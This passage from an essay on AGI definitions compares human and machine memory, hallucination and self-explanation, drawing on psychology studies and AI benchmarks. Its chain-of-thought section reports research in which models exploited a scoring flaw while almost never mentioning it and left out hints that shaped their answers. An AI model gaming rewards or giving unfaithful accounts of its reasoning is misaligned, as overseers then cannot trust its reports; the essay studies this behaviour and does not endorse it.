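Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun says that if a surgeon shuffled them at random, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as before, because its wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A suitable computer program might do better, because nearby points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, and the program could use those similarities to work out the original arrangement.

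These examples are good evidence that human intelligence is specialised, but Yampolskiy's definition of "general" is too strict. For any agent with a finite memory, there could be another with a larger memory that can learn a longer list of random numbers, so no machine anyone could build would be general either. Yampolskiy accepts that AGI in this sense is the same as superintelligence, but a real superintelligence would fail the test too.

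LeCun and Hassabis argued about this publicly in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program), so with enough time, memory and data they could in theory learn anything computable.

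Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They are right that the Turing machine argument doesn't establish much. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Easwaran suspects that much talk about general intelligence confuses what people have with Turing's idea of universal computation.

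Hassabis had a better argument about chess. LeCun had said of human players, "We suck." Hassabis found it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Carlsen's weakness against computers shows that human skill at chess is limited, but people who could invent the game can go far beyond the tasks that shaped their brains. Chollet calls people highly specialised but still credits them with "extreme generalization", the ability to handle entirely new kinds of tasks. LeCun's own view fits this surprisingly well. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he says intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, which people often do.

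People can be general without being universal, just as a general practitioner treats a wide range of complaints but doesn't perform heart surgery. The exclusion argument requires only this modest sense of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to define generality in human terms and then cite people as its best example. That reasoning would be circular as evidence that people can do everything, but choosing human breadth as a standard is fine if the choice is stated.

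### What a measure without people loses

A human baseline can be useful without showing that people are universally intelligent, just as horsepower is useful even though horses are specialised animals and a strong one can briefly produce more than ten horsepower. The unit began as a comparison that buyers understood, and it has a fixed value of about 746 watts. Many engineers still quote it, though they no longer compare engines with horses. However, a single number is less informative about a mind with many abilities than about an engine's power.

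A universal intelligence score of 0.083 has no such everyday meaning. An employer couldn't tell from it whether the agent could run an office, and nobody can express it as a percentage of AIXI's score, because AIXI's score can't be calculated. Yampolskiy argues that an agent combining the narrow AI systems of 2020 would already beat any individual person if performance were averaged over all possible problems. That agent might still have failed at many things that employers and most other people care about.

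A scale without a human reference has an advantage when systems outperform everyone in the human sample, because percentiles can no longer separate those systems. If the best person needs 100 actions to solve a new puzzle and two systems need 50 and 20, the raw counts still show that the second system was more efficient.

The harder problem is setting a threshold, because Legg and Hutter's scale is continuous and has no mark at which an agent becomes an AGI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still use that scale as a theoretical guide, but they place AGI on it at roughly the median human. They say they don't need a precise score because they are interested in the large gap between AGI and superintelligence. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular machine has reached AGI.

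They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Somebody would then have to decide which tasks interest people and how much each one counts. Majumdar argues that this choice is unavoidable, because a system can only be an AGI relative to a distribution of tasks, and that a very small change in the distribution can change whether a system qualifies. For example, if the threshold is success on 95% of tasks and a system passes exactly 95%, adding slightly more of the tasks it fails would disqualify it.

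## Should AGI need perfect recall?

People forget conversations and get the dates of battles wrong, yet they often expect a thinking machine to remember everything, and it can seem odd to call a system generally intelligent if it makes the same mistakes. "Perfect recall" also covers several separate abilities. A week after a meeting, a good witness might still have the discussion in memory, recall the relevant part when asked, and repeat an important remark word for word. If she has forgotten who made the remark, she might avoid making up a plausible name, and she might know which parts of the meeting she can't answer questions about. Ordinary people are very good at storing new experiences and bad at repeating exact words, so the same demand can be modest for one ability and superhuman for another.

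### What people store and what they can retrieve

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), the psychologist Lionel Standing showed volunteers 10,000 pictures over five days, for five seconds each. Two days later he showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and asked which they had seen. They were right 83% of the time. Guessing alone would give 50%, so 83% is the score we would expect if they recognised about 6,600 of the pictures and guessed at the rest.

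In *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details* (2008), Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and colleagues tested whether people remember the details of pictures or only the gist. Fourteen people looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then picked which object in each pair they had seen. They were right 92% of the time when the new object was of a different kind, 88% when it was another example of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state or position.

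Such memories can last for decades. *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces* (Harry Bahrick and colleagues, 1975) tested 392 former high-school students, and those who had left school more than thirty years earlier still recognised about nine in ten of their classmates' faces. They could recall far fewer names without help.

People forget exact wording much faster. In *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse*, Jacqueline Sachs (1967) played people recorded passages and then repeated one sentence, sometimes with a change. After 80 more syllables, or less than half a minute of speech, listeners still noticed changes in meaning but did little better than guessing when only the wording had changed. People can memorize long texts. Many Muslims know the whole Quran by heart, but learning it usually takes them years of practice.

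### What people remember that never happened

In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read lists of 12 words to 36 students. One list contained "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired", "dream" and other words related to sleep, but not "sleep" itself. After each list, the students wrote down the words they were reasonably sure they had heard. They recalled 65% of the words on the lists, and for 40% of the lists they also wrote down the missing related word. In a second experiment with longer lists, they wrote down the missing word for 55% of the lists, and many students said they specifically remembered hearing it.

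The lists are designed to cause this mistake, so people don't normally invent things 40% of the time. They gave other words that were not on the list only about 14 times per 100 lists.

A few people can say what they did on almost any date in the past few decades. In *False Memories in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory Individuals* (2013), Lawrence Patihis and colleagues compared 20 of them with 38 people of similar age and sex. Both groups were about equally likely to wrongly recognize words missing from lists like Roediger and McDermott's. The researchers also mentioned footage of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. No such footage exists, but 20% of the people with exceptional memories said they had seen it, as did 29% of the others. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much. A test that allowed no false memories would therefore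 exclude even people with some of the best memories known.

A sincere, confident but false memory or explanation is called a confabulation in people and usually a hallucination in language models. Knowing what one doesn't know helps protect against such errors, and people can do this to some extent. Joseph Hart (1965), in *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience*, asked students general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, they said whether they felt they would recognise the answer. On a later multiple-choice test, they picked the right answer about three-quarters of the time when they had said yes, and less than half the time when they had said no.

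People are less good at calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right. *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, found that when volunteers put the odds that an answer was correct at 100 to 1, they were right about 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply.

### The case for forgetting

Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist who became a professional memory performer, could repeat long tables of numbers years after seeing them. The psychologist Alexander Luria, who studied him for decades, gave him a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6 (*The Mind of a Mnemonist*, 1968). Shereshevsky memorised it like any other table and didn't notice the pattern. He also had trouble recognising faces, because to him they changed with every expression. His is only one case, and his vivid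 mental imagery may have caused these problems, but it shows that remembering every detail doesn't guarantee seeing what the details have in common.

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), John Anderson and Lael Schooler counted how often words recurred in New York Times headlines, among other sources. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and this decline followed much the same curve as forgetting in laboratory experiments. A memory that lets unused information fade therefore gives people easier access to the information they are most likely to need.

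Burnell and colleagues list forgetting as a separate ability. They define it as removing "outdated, wrong, or irrelevant information from memory", by compressing or deleting memories, and say it is important for storing and retrieving information efficiently. On this view, a system that never forgot anything could have a worse memory than a person.

When people forget something, the memory often still exists but is harder to reach. The psychologist Robert Bjork discusses this effect, called retrieval inhibition, in a 1989 chapter that Burnell and colleagues cite. Someone who has moved house benefits from no longer thinking of the old address when filling in a form, even if they could still find the old house. Computer storage is cheap, so a machine could likewise keep everything, including the old address, as long as it put the new one on the form.

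*A Definition of AGI* includes a test of this kind. A user tells the AI that they now weigh 160 pounds, not 155, and a week later asks for their body mass index, which depends on weight. To pass, the AI has to use the new figure.

### How GPT-5 scored zero for storage

The framework in *A Definition of AGI* gives ten points each to ten abilities, two of which concern long-term memory. The points for storage and retrieval break down as follows:

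| Ability | What an AI must do | Points available | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative storage | Link names with faces or voices, follow a user's preferences, carry out a procedure learned earlier | 4 | 0 |
| Meaningful storage | Remember the gist of stories, films and past conversations | 3 | 0 |
| Verbatim storage | Reproduce short texts, sets of words and designs | 3 | 0 |
| Retrieval fluency | Quickly produce words, ideas, names and sketches | 6 | 4 |
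| Retrieval precision | Answer without inventing facts | 4 | 0 |

The storage tests run in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. Most require the AI to remember something after "48 hours' worth of experiences", and some after a week's worth. Many of the tasks are easy for people. The AI might have to name a few cartoon aliens it has met before, explain the main conflict in a 3,000-word story, or keep using the Oxford comma because a user asked it to.

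In one of the harder verbatim tasks, the AI sees a set of 10 to 20 words and must later recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must have been in the set. Roediger and McDermott's students would have met the second requirement, but they recalled only 65% of the words straight after hearing them, without a two-day delay. A person who could study the set several times might well pass. The framework doesn't specify how many times the AI sees the set, so the test could be an ordinary demand or one that most people would fail.

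This doesn't change GPT-5's result, because it also scored zero on the easy storage tasks. A language model like GPT-5 normally learns in two ways. Training changes its parameters, but that stops before release. It can also learn from the text in a conversation, but a new conversation starts without that text. *A Definition of AGI* compares the result to amnesia and calls long-term storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning and retaining knowledge and skills after release, would remove that bottleneck.

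Burnell and colleagues also want AI systems to learn continuously, but they distinguish a failure to learn from a failure of memory. A system that can recall old facts but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that learns a fact and loses it a week later has a memory problem. A single test a week later can't show which problem a system has, so an evaluator would also have to test it soon after it sees the material.

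For retrieval fluency, GPT-5 had to do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult on tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute. For precision, it needed a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, again without search. The framework gives no human score for SimpleQA, although elsewhere it uses measured human performance as the pass mark, such as 86% on a test of logical reasoning. Nothing in the framework shows that a well-educated adult would meet the 5% limit, even if it may be a good target for a product.

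### Notes as memory

Developers have since added ways for models to keep information for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one in Codex, the company's programming tool. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up, earlier models summarized their work, and each summary could lose a useful detail, such as why an attempted repair had failed. Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. OpenAI released this as an experimental option and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks.

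How many of the ten storage points Astra would earn can't be determined from this description of the mechanism. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was preserved, which is some evidence that keeping information helps with difficult tasks. But that test does not measure whether Astra remembers a colleague's name two days later.

Astra's storage score would also depend on whether its notes counted as an external tool. If they did, the evaluator would turn them off, and Astra might score zero like GPT-5. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for strengths that hide a weakness, and applies it to very long context windows used in place of long-term memory. It says this approach takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. As one alternative, it suggests a module that keeps adjusting the parameters as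 the model gains experience.

Burnell and colleagues would probably count Astra's notes, because they want to evaluate a system together with its built-in tools and measure how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. This seems the better approach for a standard based on what people can do, since we test people's memory without asking which brain cells they use. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that looks up a historical event on the internet shows only that it can search. Astra's notes are different because they record what happened to Astra itself.

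A system can keep notes and still have a poor memory. Clive Wearing, a musician who lost the ability to form lasting memories, kept a diary in which he wrote again and again that he had just woken up for the first time, crossing out earlier entries like it. He had the information on paper but couldn't use it to understand his past. Notes are also better for facts than for skills. A beginner can write down everything a violin teacher says and still play badly a week later. A test of lasting learning should therefore include a skill that improves with practice and check whether the system uses what it has stored without being reminded.

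### Measuring invented answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for factual knowledge and invented answers from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The questions are meant to be ones that only an expert in the field could answer from memory. One asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. The model can't use tools, and it is told that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

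The hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct answers, and a the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers are not in the formula. The rate therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one, and not how often its answers are wrong overall. The benchmark's main score, the net score, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

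Results from November 2025 show how much these measures differ. The wrong-answer figures and net scores below follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues report. The last row is a hypothetical model that declines every question.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 |
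| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of the 36 tested, so a low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show ability. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the results from Artificial Analysis, at 1%.

The rates for leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 4% in October, a figure that also appears in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for the first GPT-6 Astra. The October version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy for the models, so Astra's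 higher rate in November does not show that it got worse.

Even the best model on the benchmark has a hallucination rate close to 59%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 21% that it gets wrong, which is about 57%. A user who asked it 100 of these very hard questions would get about 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones, and 9 that were incomplete or missing.

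A high hallucination rate can come from sensible guessing. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100, is 70% sure of another 30, and has no idea about the last 10. If it is well calibrated and answers the first 90, it will get 81 right and 9 wrong. Its hallucination rate will be 9 out of the 19 questions it didn't get right, or 47%, and its net score will be 72. If it answers only the 60 it is certain of, its hallucination rate will be zero, but its net score will fall to 60. On the 30 doubtful questions, a person would say "I think it's 1987, but I'm not sure." The benchmark's instructions call for just the answer, so a model that would normally express its doubts may not be able to.

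Artificial Analysis has published no human baseline for any of this. Most adults would know almost none of the answers, so their hallucination rate would depend on how often they said "I don't know". Few people would invent a figure for the energy in coal coke, but they might guess more often at a medical or legal question if they had heard something about the topic. Researchers could easily find out by giving a sample of adults the same questions and instructions, without their phones. Until someone does, nobody can say whether 59% is worse than a typical person's rate or whether 4% is better.

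### Which kind of memory to require

Lasting learning is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, not a superhuman one. Nearly everyone can learn a colleague's name on Monday and use it on Wednesday, and people rely on this ability in almost every job. Wearing and others with severe amnesia are rare exceptions, and a rule that required most human abilities instead of all could still count these people as generally intelligent.

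Flawless recall is superhuman. Standing's volunteers failed to recognise about a third of the pictures, Sachs's listeners forgot the wording of a sentence within half a minute, and even people with exceptional memories remembered footage that didn't exist. A test that requires word-for-word memory should at least allow the machine the mistakes that people make after the same exposure and delay.

It is harder to decide how much a machine may make up. People invent some things and are often too confident, but they can also say that they don't know, and they judge whether they know something better than chance. A typical-adult standard would therefore allow some invention but still require a machine to recognise many of the gaps in its knowledge. A system that almost never admitted ignorance would fail that standard, no matter how many facts it knew.

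Users may still need more than this. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that factual information "should never be made up", although an attempt that might not work can be useful in other tasks, such as writing software. There are good reasons to be stricter with a machine than with a friend. Millions of people may rely on the same model and receive the same false answer, and a fluent written reply lacks the hesitation that might warn them. Jackson and colleagues add that most benchmarks reward guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than a blank one, so developers have had a reason to build models that guess.

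How strict to be depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses k, answering is better than declining when the chance of being right is more than k/(1 + k). In a pub quiz with no penalty, k is 0 and any guess is worthwhile. In AA-Omniscience's net score, k is 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. For the dose of a dangerous drug, k might be 99, and the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. No single hallucination rate suits both the quiz and the prescription, but a well-calibrated model could follow the right rule in each. A hospital could reasonably refuse to use a model unless it was much better calibrated than Fischhoff's volunteers, without denying that the model was an AGI.

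## Should AGI be able to explain itself?

A loan officer turns down an application, and the applicant asks why. At least four different things could count as an explanation:

- A justification gives good reasons for the decision, such as an income too low to cover the repayments.
- A causal report states truthfully what led to the decision. The officer may have good reasons on paper but have refused because the applicant reminded her of somebody who never paid.
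- Knowledge of limits tells her how far to trust her own judgement. She might know that she often misjudges people who are self-employed.
- An open mechanism lets somebody else inspect the process behind the decision, as an auditor can inspect the formulas in a spreadsheet.

Ordinary adults routinely justify their decisions, but nobody can show an auditor the brain processes that produced them. Requiring an AGI to explain itself is therefore a modest demand if it means giving justifications, but a superhuman one if it means exposing its internal workings.

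### The explanation clause on Metaculus

Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition of AGI included "self-understanding" but no test for it. The forecasting site Metaculus is more specific. Its two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive both require one "unified" system to pass a set of tests.

In the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a unified system should be able to talk about its own work. It might explain how it solved an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or say how far it has got in a video game and which objects it can see there. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what is too big. The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), has nearly the same clause,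 but its examples are answering questions and assembling a model.

Anthony adds that the clause is "not really meant to be an additional capability of 'introspection'". It is there to rule out a system "cobbled together" from specialist programs, such as one for exams and another for Atari games. A justification would satisfy it. For example, a student can explain why an angle must be 40 degrees without knowing what went on in her head when she solved the problem.

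Explanation is an unreliable sign of unity, though. A developer could connect a language model to a separate game-playing program and have it write plausible commentary on the moves without access to how the program chose them. People, too, have given plausible explanations for choices without access to how those choices were made.

### Explaining an action somebody else caused

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga studied a patient known as PS, who could read with both halves but speak only with the left. Gazzaniga showed written commands to the right half and then asked PS aloud why he had acted as he did. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts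 that when the command was "stand up", PS stood and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch", although the half of his brain that gave this answer had not seen the command.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a similar case. The left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken claw, and the right half saw a snow scene. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken, and his left hand picked a picture of a shovel. When asked about both choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning the chicken shed. His explanation for the shovel was a reasonable justification, but it was false as an account of what caused him to pick it.

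These cases come from a small, varied group of patients. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) also points out that the two halves of the brain communicate more than the classic account suggests. Patients can report, even in words, that something appeared on either side and where it was, so those who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify it. The cases show that someone can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often typical adults do so.

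Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this in people who had not had surgery. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the volunteer had rejected, then asked why the volunteer had chosen it.

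Volunteers noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Making the two faces less alike didn't help them notice. Most of the volunteers then defended a choice they hadn't made, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as when they explained their real choices.

Some of the reasons must have been invented, because they cited features only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the volunteer had chosen a blonde. Others must have come from the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the substituted photograph wasn't smiling. Many were too general to classify because they could apply to either face. The experiment shows that ordinary people can confabulate reasons fluently, but it doesn't show that their everyday reasons are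 usually false. The volunteers also had little at stake and no reason to suspect a trick.

### Plausible reasons

In the best-known work on how people report the causes of their own behavior, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

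In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third said they probably had. Even these students may have been guessing, because for some words far more students reported being influenced than could have been.

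Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice with a theory about what generally causes such choices. Their best evidence comes from a study of 152 students who read an upsetting extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version without a passage about a baby's dirty crib. Leaving it out made no measurable difference to the emotional effect, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it gave almost exactly the same answer when predicting its effect. Since people could give that answer without having read the passage, the readers probably didn't get theirs by looking inward.

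On this theory, people should be right about what influenced them when the influence is both noticeable and plausible. Someone who moved house after a burglary can probably explain why. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't give an error rate for human explanations in general.

### When people's reports are accurate

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson and colleagues found that people can know a lot about how they make some choices. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent, which were described in a table with nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature had actually mattered,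 and compared these estimates with the reports.

The average correlation between the two was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. In a study of choices between films, the correlation was 0.57. Participants were worse at identifying the method they had used, such as looking at a single feature or weighing several. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, though guessing would have given about 17%.

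The researchers also checked whether people were just applying theories about choice, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. They showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for estimating the weights accurately. The strangers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People evidently knew something about their own choices that an observer could not work out from the same record.

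The conditions favoured accurate reports. The features were laid out in a table, the choices were repetitive, and participants were told to pay attention to how they chose. In the studies of homes, about half the participants relied on only one feature, which is easy to report, although the correlations remained high when those participants were excluded. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

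These results are compatible with the stocking study, because the renters were reporting on features they had deliberately considered, while the shoppers were asked about an influence they hadn't noticed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly defends introspection by arguing that its proper object is the process of deciding, not the outside causes of that process. This may answer the stocking study's challenge to introspection, but the shoppers were still wrong about what caused their choices. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan wants to know about outside causes too.

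### Hints that models leave out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and it looks like an account of what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to read directly, so researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint added, and select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint must usually have caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

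*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models mention the hints they use to answer questions. It used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where a scoring flaw gave full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

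Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 gave very different figures, so no single percentage describes how faithful it is. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps R1 needs to discuss a misleading hint because it conflicts with the rest of the model's working, which a correct hint does not.

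Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. A model may answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a plausible argument both times. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* finds that models trained to reason do better on such tests but are still not entirely faithful.

Claude's 25% isn't directly comparable with the third of students who accepted that the word pairs had influenced them, because the students were answering a direct question, while the models were only writing out their working. The influences also differ. A professor's opinion is noticeable and a plausible reason for changing an answer, so on Nisbett and Wilson's theory a typical person should be able to report it. Someone who copies from a neighbour in an exam normally knows it, even if he won't admit it. The omissions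 may therefore put these models below the typical adult, but a proper comparison would give people and models the same questions and hints, then ask both what had influenced them. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Noticing an injected thought

A chain of thought may leave things out even if the model has some access to its internal state. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

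With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about one trial in five. It did so before the concept could have affected anything it had written, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. But it also described the thought as "overly intense", and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that such details may be embellishments with no basis in the model's internal state, even in a report that names the right concept.

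The follow-up *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials contain an injected thought. It scores noticing an injection separately from naming the right concept. The trials without an injection matter because a model that always answered "yes" would catch every injection without detecting anything. Suppose instead that a model catches one injection in five and never raises a false alarm. In 100 trials, it would catch 10 of the 50 injections and correctly report nothing in the other 50 trials. That makes 60 correct answers, only 10 more than a model that always answered "no". But every "yes" would be true, so its positive reports would be worth taking seriously even though its "no" answers would reveal little.

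Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason for it. Johansson's volunteers, by contrast, accepted the swapped face even though they had originally preferred the other one. The model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, which is some evidence that it can consult that state.

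Noticing a foreign pattern is far from explaining a decision. A person who notices a sudden headache may not know why she voted as she did. The test also has no baseline for typical adults, because nobody can inject a chosen thought into a healthy brain. The nearest human equivalent may be Wilder Penfield's work in the 1930s and 1940s, in which he electrically stimulated the brains of patients who were awake for epilepsy surgery and they described the experiences it caused.

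### Self-monitoring in the DeepMind taxonomy

Burnell and colleagues include metacognition among their ten faculties. They define it as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them, and divide it as follows:

| Part | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing one's limitations, how one learns, what one has in memory, and how one tends to behave |
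| Monitoring | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, how well learning is going, whether one has made an error, and where a piece of information came from |
| Control | Correcting errors and choosing suitable ways to learn |

Most of the list concerns a system's knowledge of its own limits. Nothing in it requires a system to explain why it gave an answer, although judging where information came from is close. A witness does this when she remembers whether she saw the getaway car or only read about it. A model could show the same ability by distinguishing a date in the document it has just read from one it learned in training.

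The taxonomy doesn't require a system's mechanism to be open to inspection, because it covers what a system can do, not how it does it. It doesn't strictly require introspection either. Burnell and colleagues remark that self-knowledge could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. A model could learn about its weaknesses from published test results, just as a pupil can learn from her marks that she is bad at algebra.

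They score systems against a sample of people, so a system can make the sort of mistakes people make about themselves and still reach the median. They acknowledge large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, so for now it is hard to say where any system would rank.

### Intelligence and accountability

Henri Poincaré, whom Nisbett and Wilson quote, wrote that one of his main mathematical ideas came to him without anything in his earlier thoughts seeming to have prepared him for it. He couldn't give a causal report of the discovery, but he could justify the result with a proof. If general intelligence required accurate causal reports, Poincaré would have lacked it when he made this discovery, and so would the shoppers in the stocking study. The exclusion argument therefore applies to requiring causal reports, and it applies equally to requiring an open mechanism.

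John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automated decisions in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. When a judge explains a sentence, we accept an account in terms of reasons, beliefs and goals, without asking what happened in the judge's brain cells. They think the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for a machine. The experiments on human self-knowledge support their premise that people are opaque too.

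Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and discuss what this means for automated transport.

A car crash shows why it might be reasonable to expect more transparency from a machine than from a person. If a human driver says, "I thought the road was clear", we can make sense of it, because we know how people misjudge roads. A driverless car might have made the same error because of a sticker on a sign that no person would have misread. That gives engineers more reason to examine the car's software than a human driver's mind, especially as the same software may be running in thousands of other cars. They also have a better chance of finding the fault, because they can inspect software directly.

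The car would be just as intelligent if its software were impossible to read, though it would be harder to repair and to trust. The argument of Zerilli and colleagues works well against making transparency a condition of intelligence, but human opacity doesn't justify accepting the same opacity in a machine if we can do better. We also have other ways to hold people responsible. For example, a loan officer has a supervisor, and an applicant can appeal and perhaps get the officer dismissed.

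A typical-adult standard of AGI can reasonably require a system to justify its answers, have a fair idea of its own limits, and truthfully report obvious influences, such as having copied the answer, because most people can do these things. If people do as well on the 2025 test as Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts, the hints that the models omitted count against them on the last requirement. Any requirement that a system's mechanism be open belongs in the rules for its use, which don't depend on how general the system is. For example, a bank may need to open up a simple credit-scoring program that is clearly not an AGI.

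## What a fair comparison between people and machines requires

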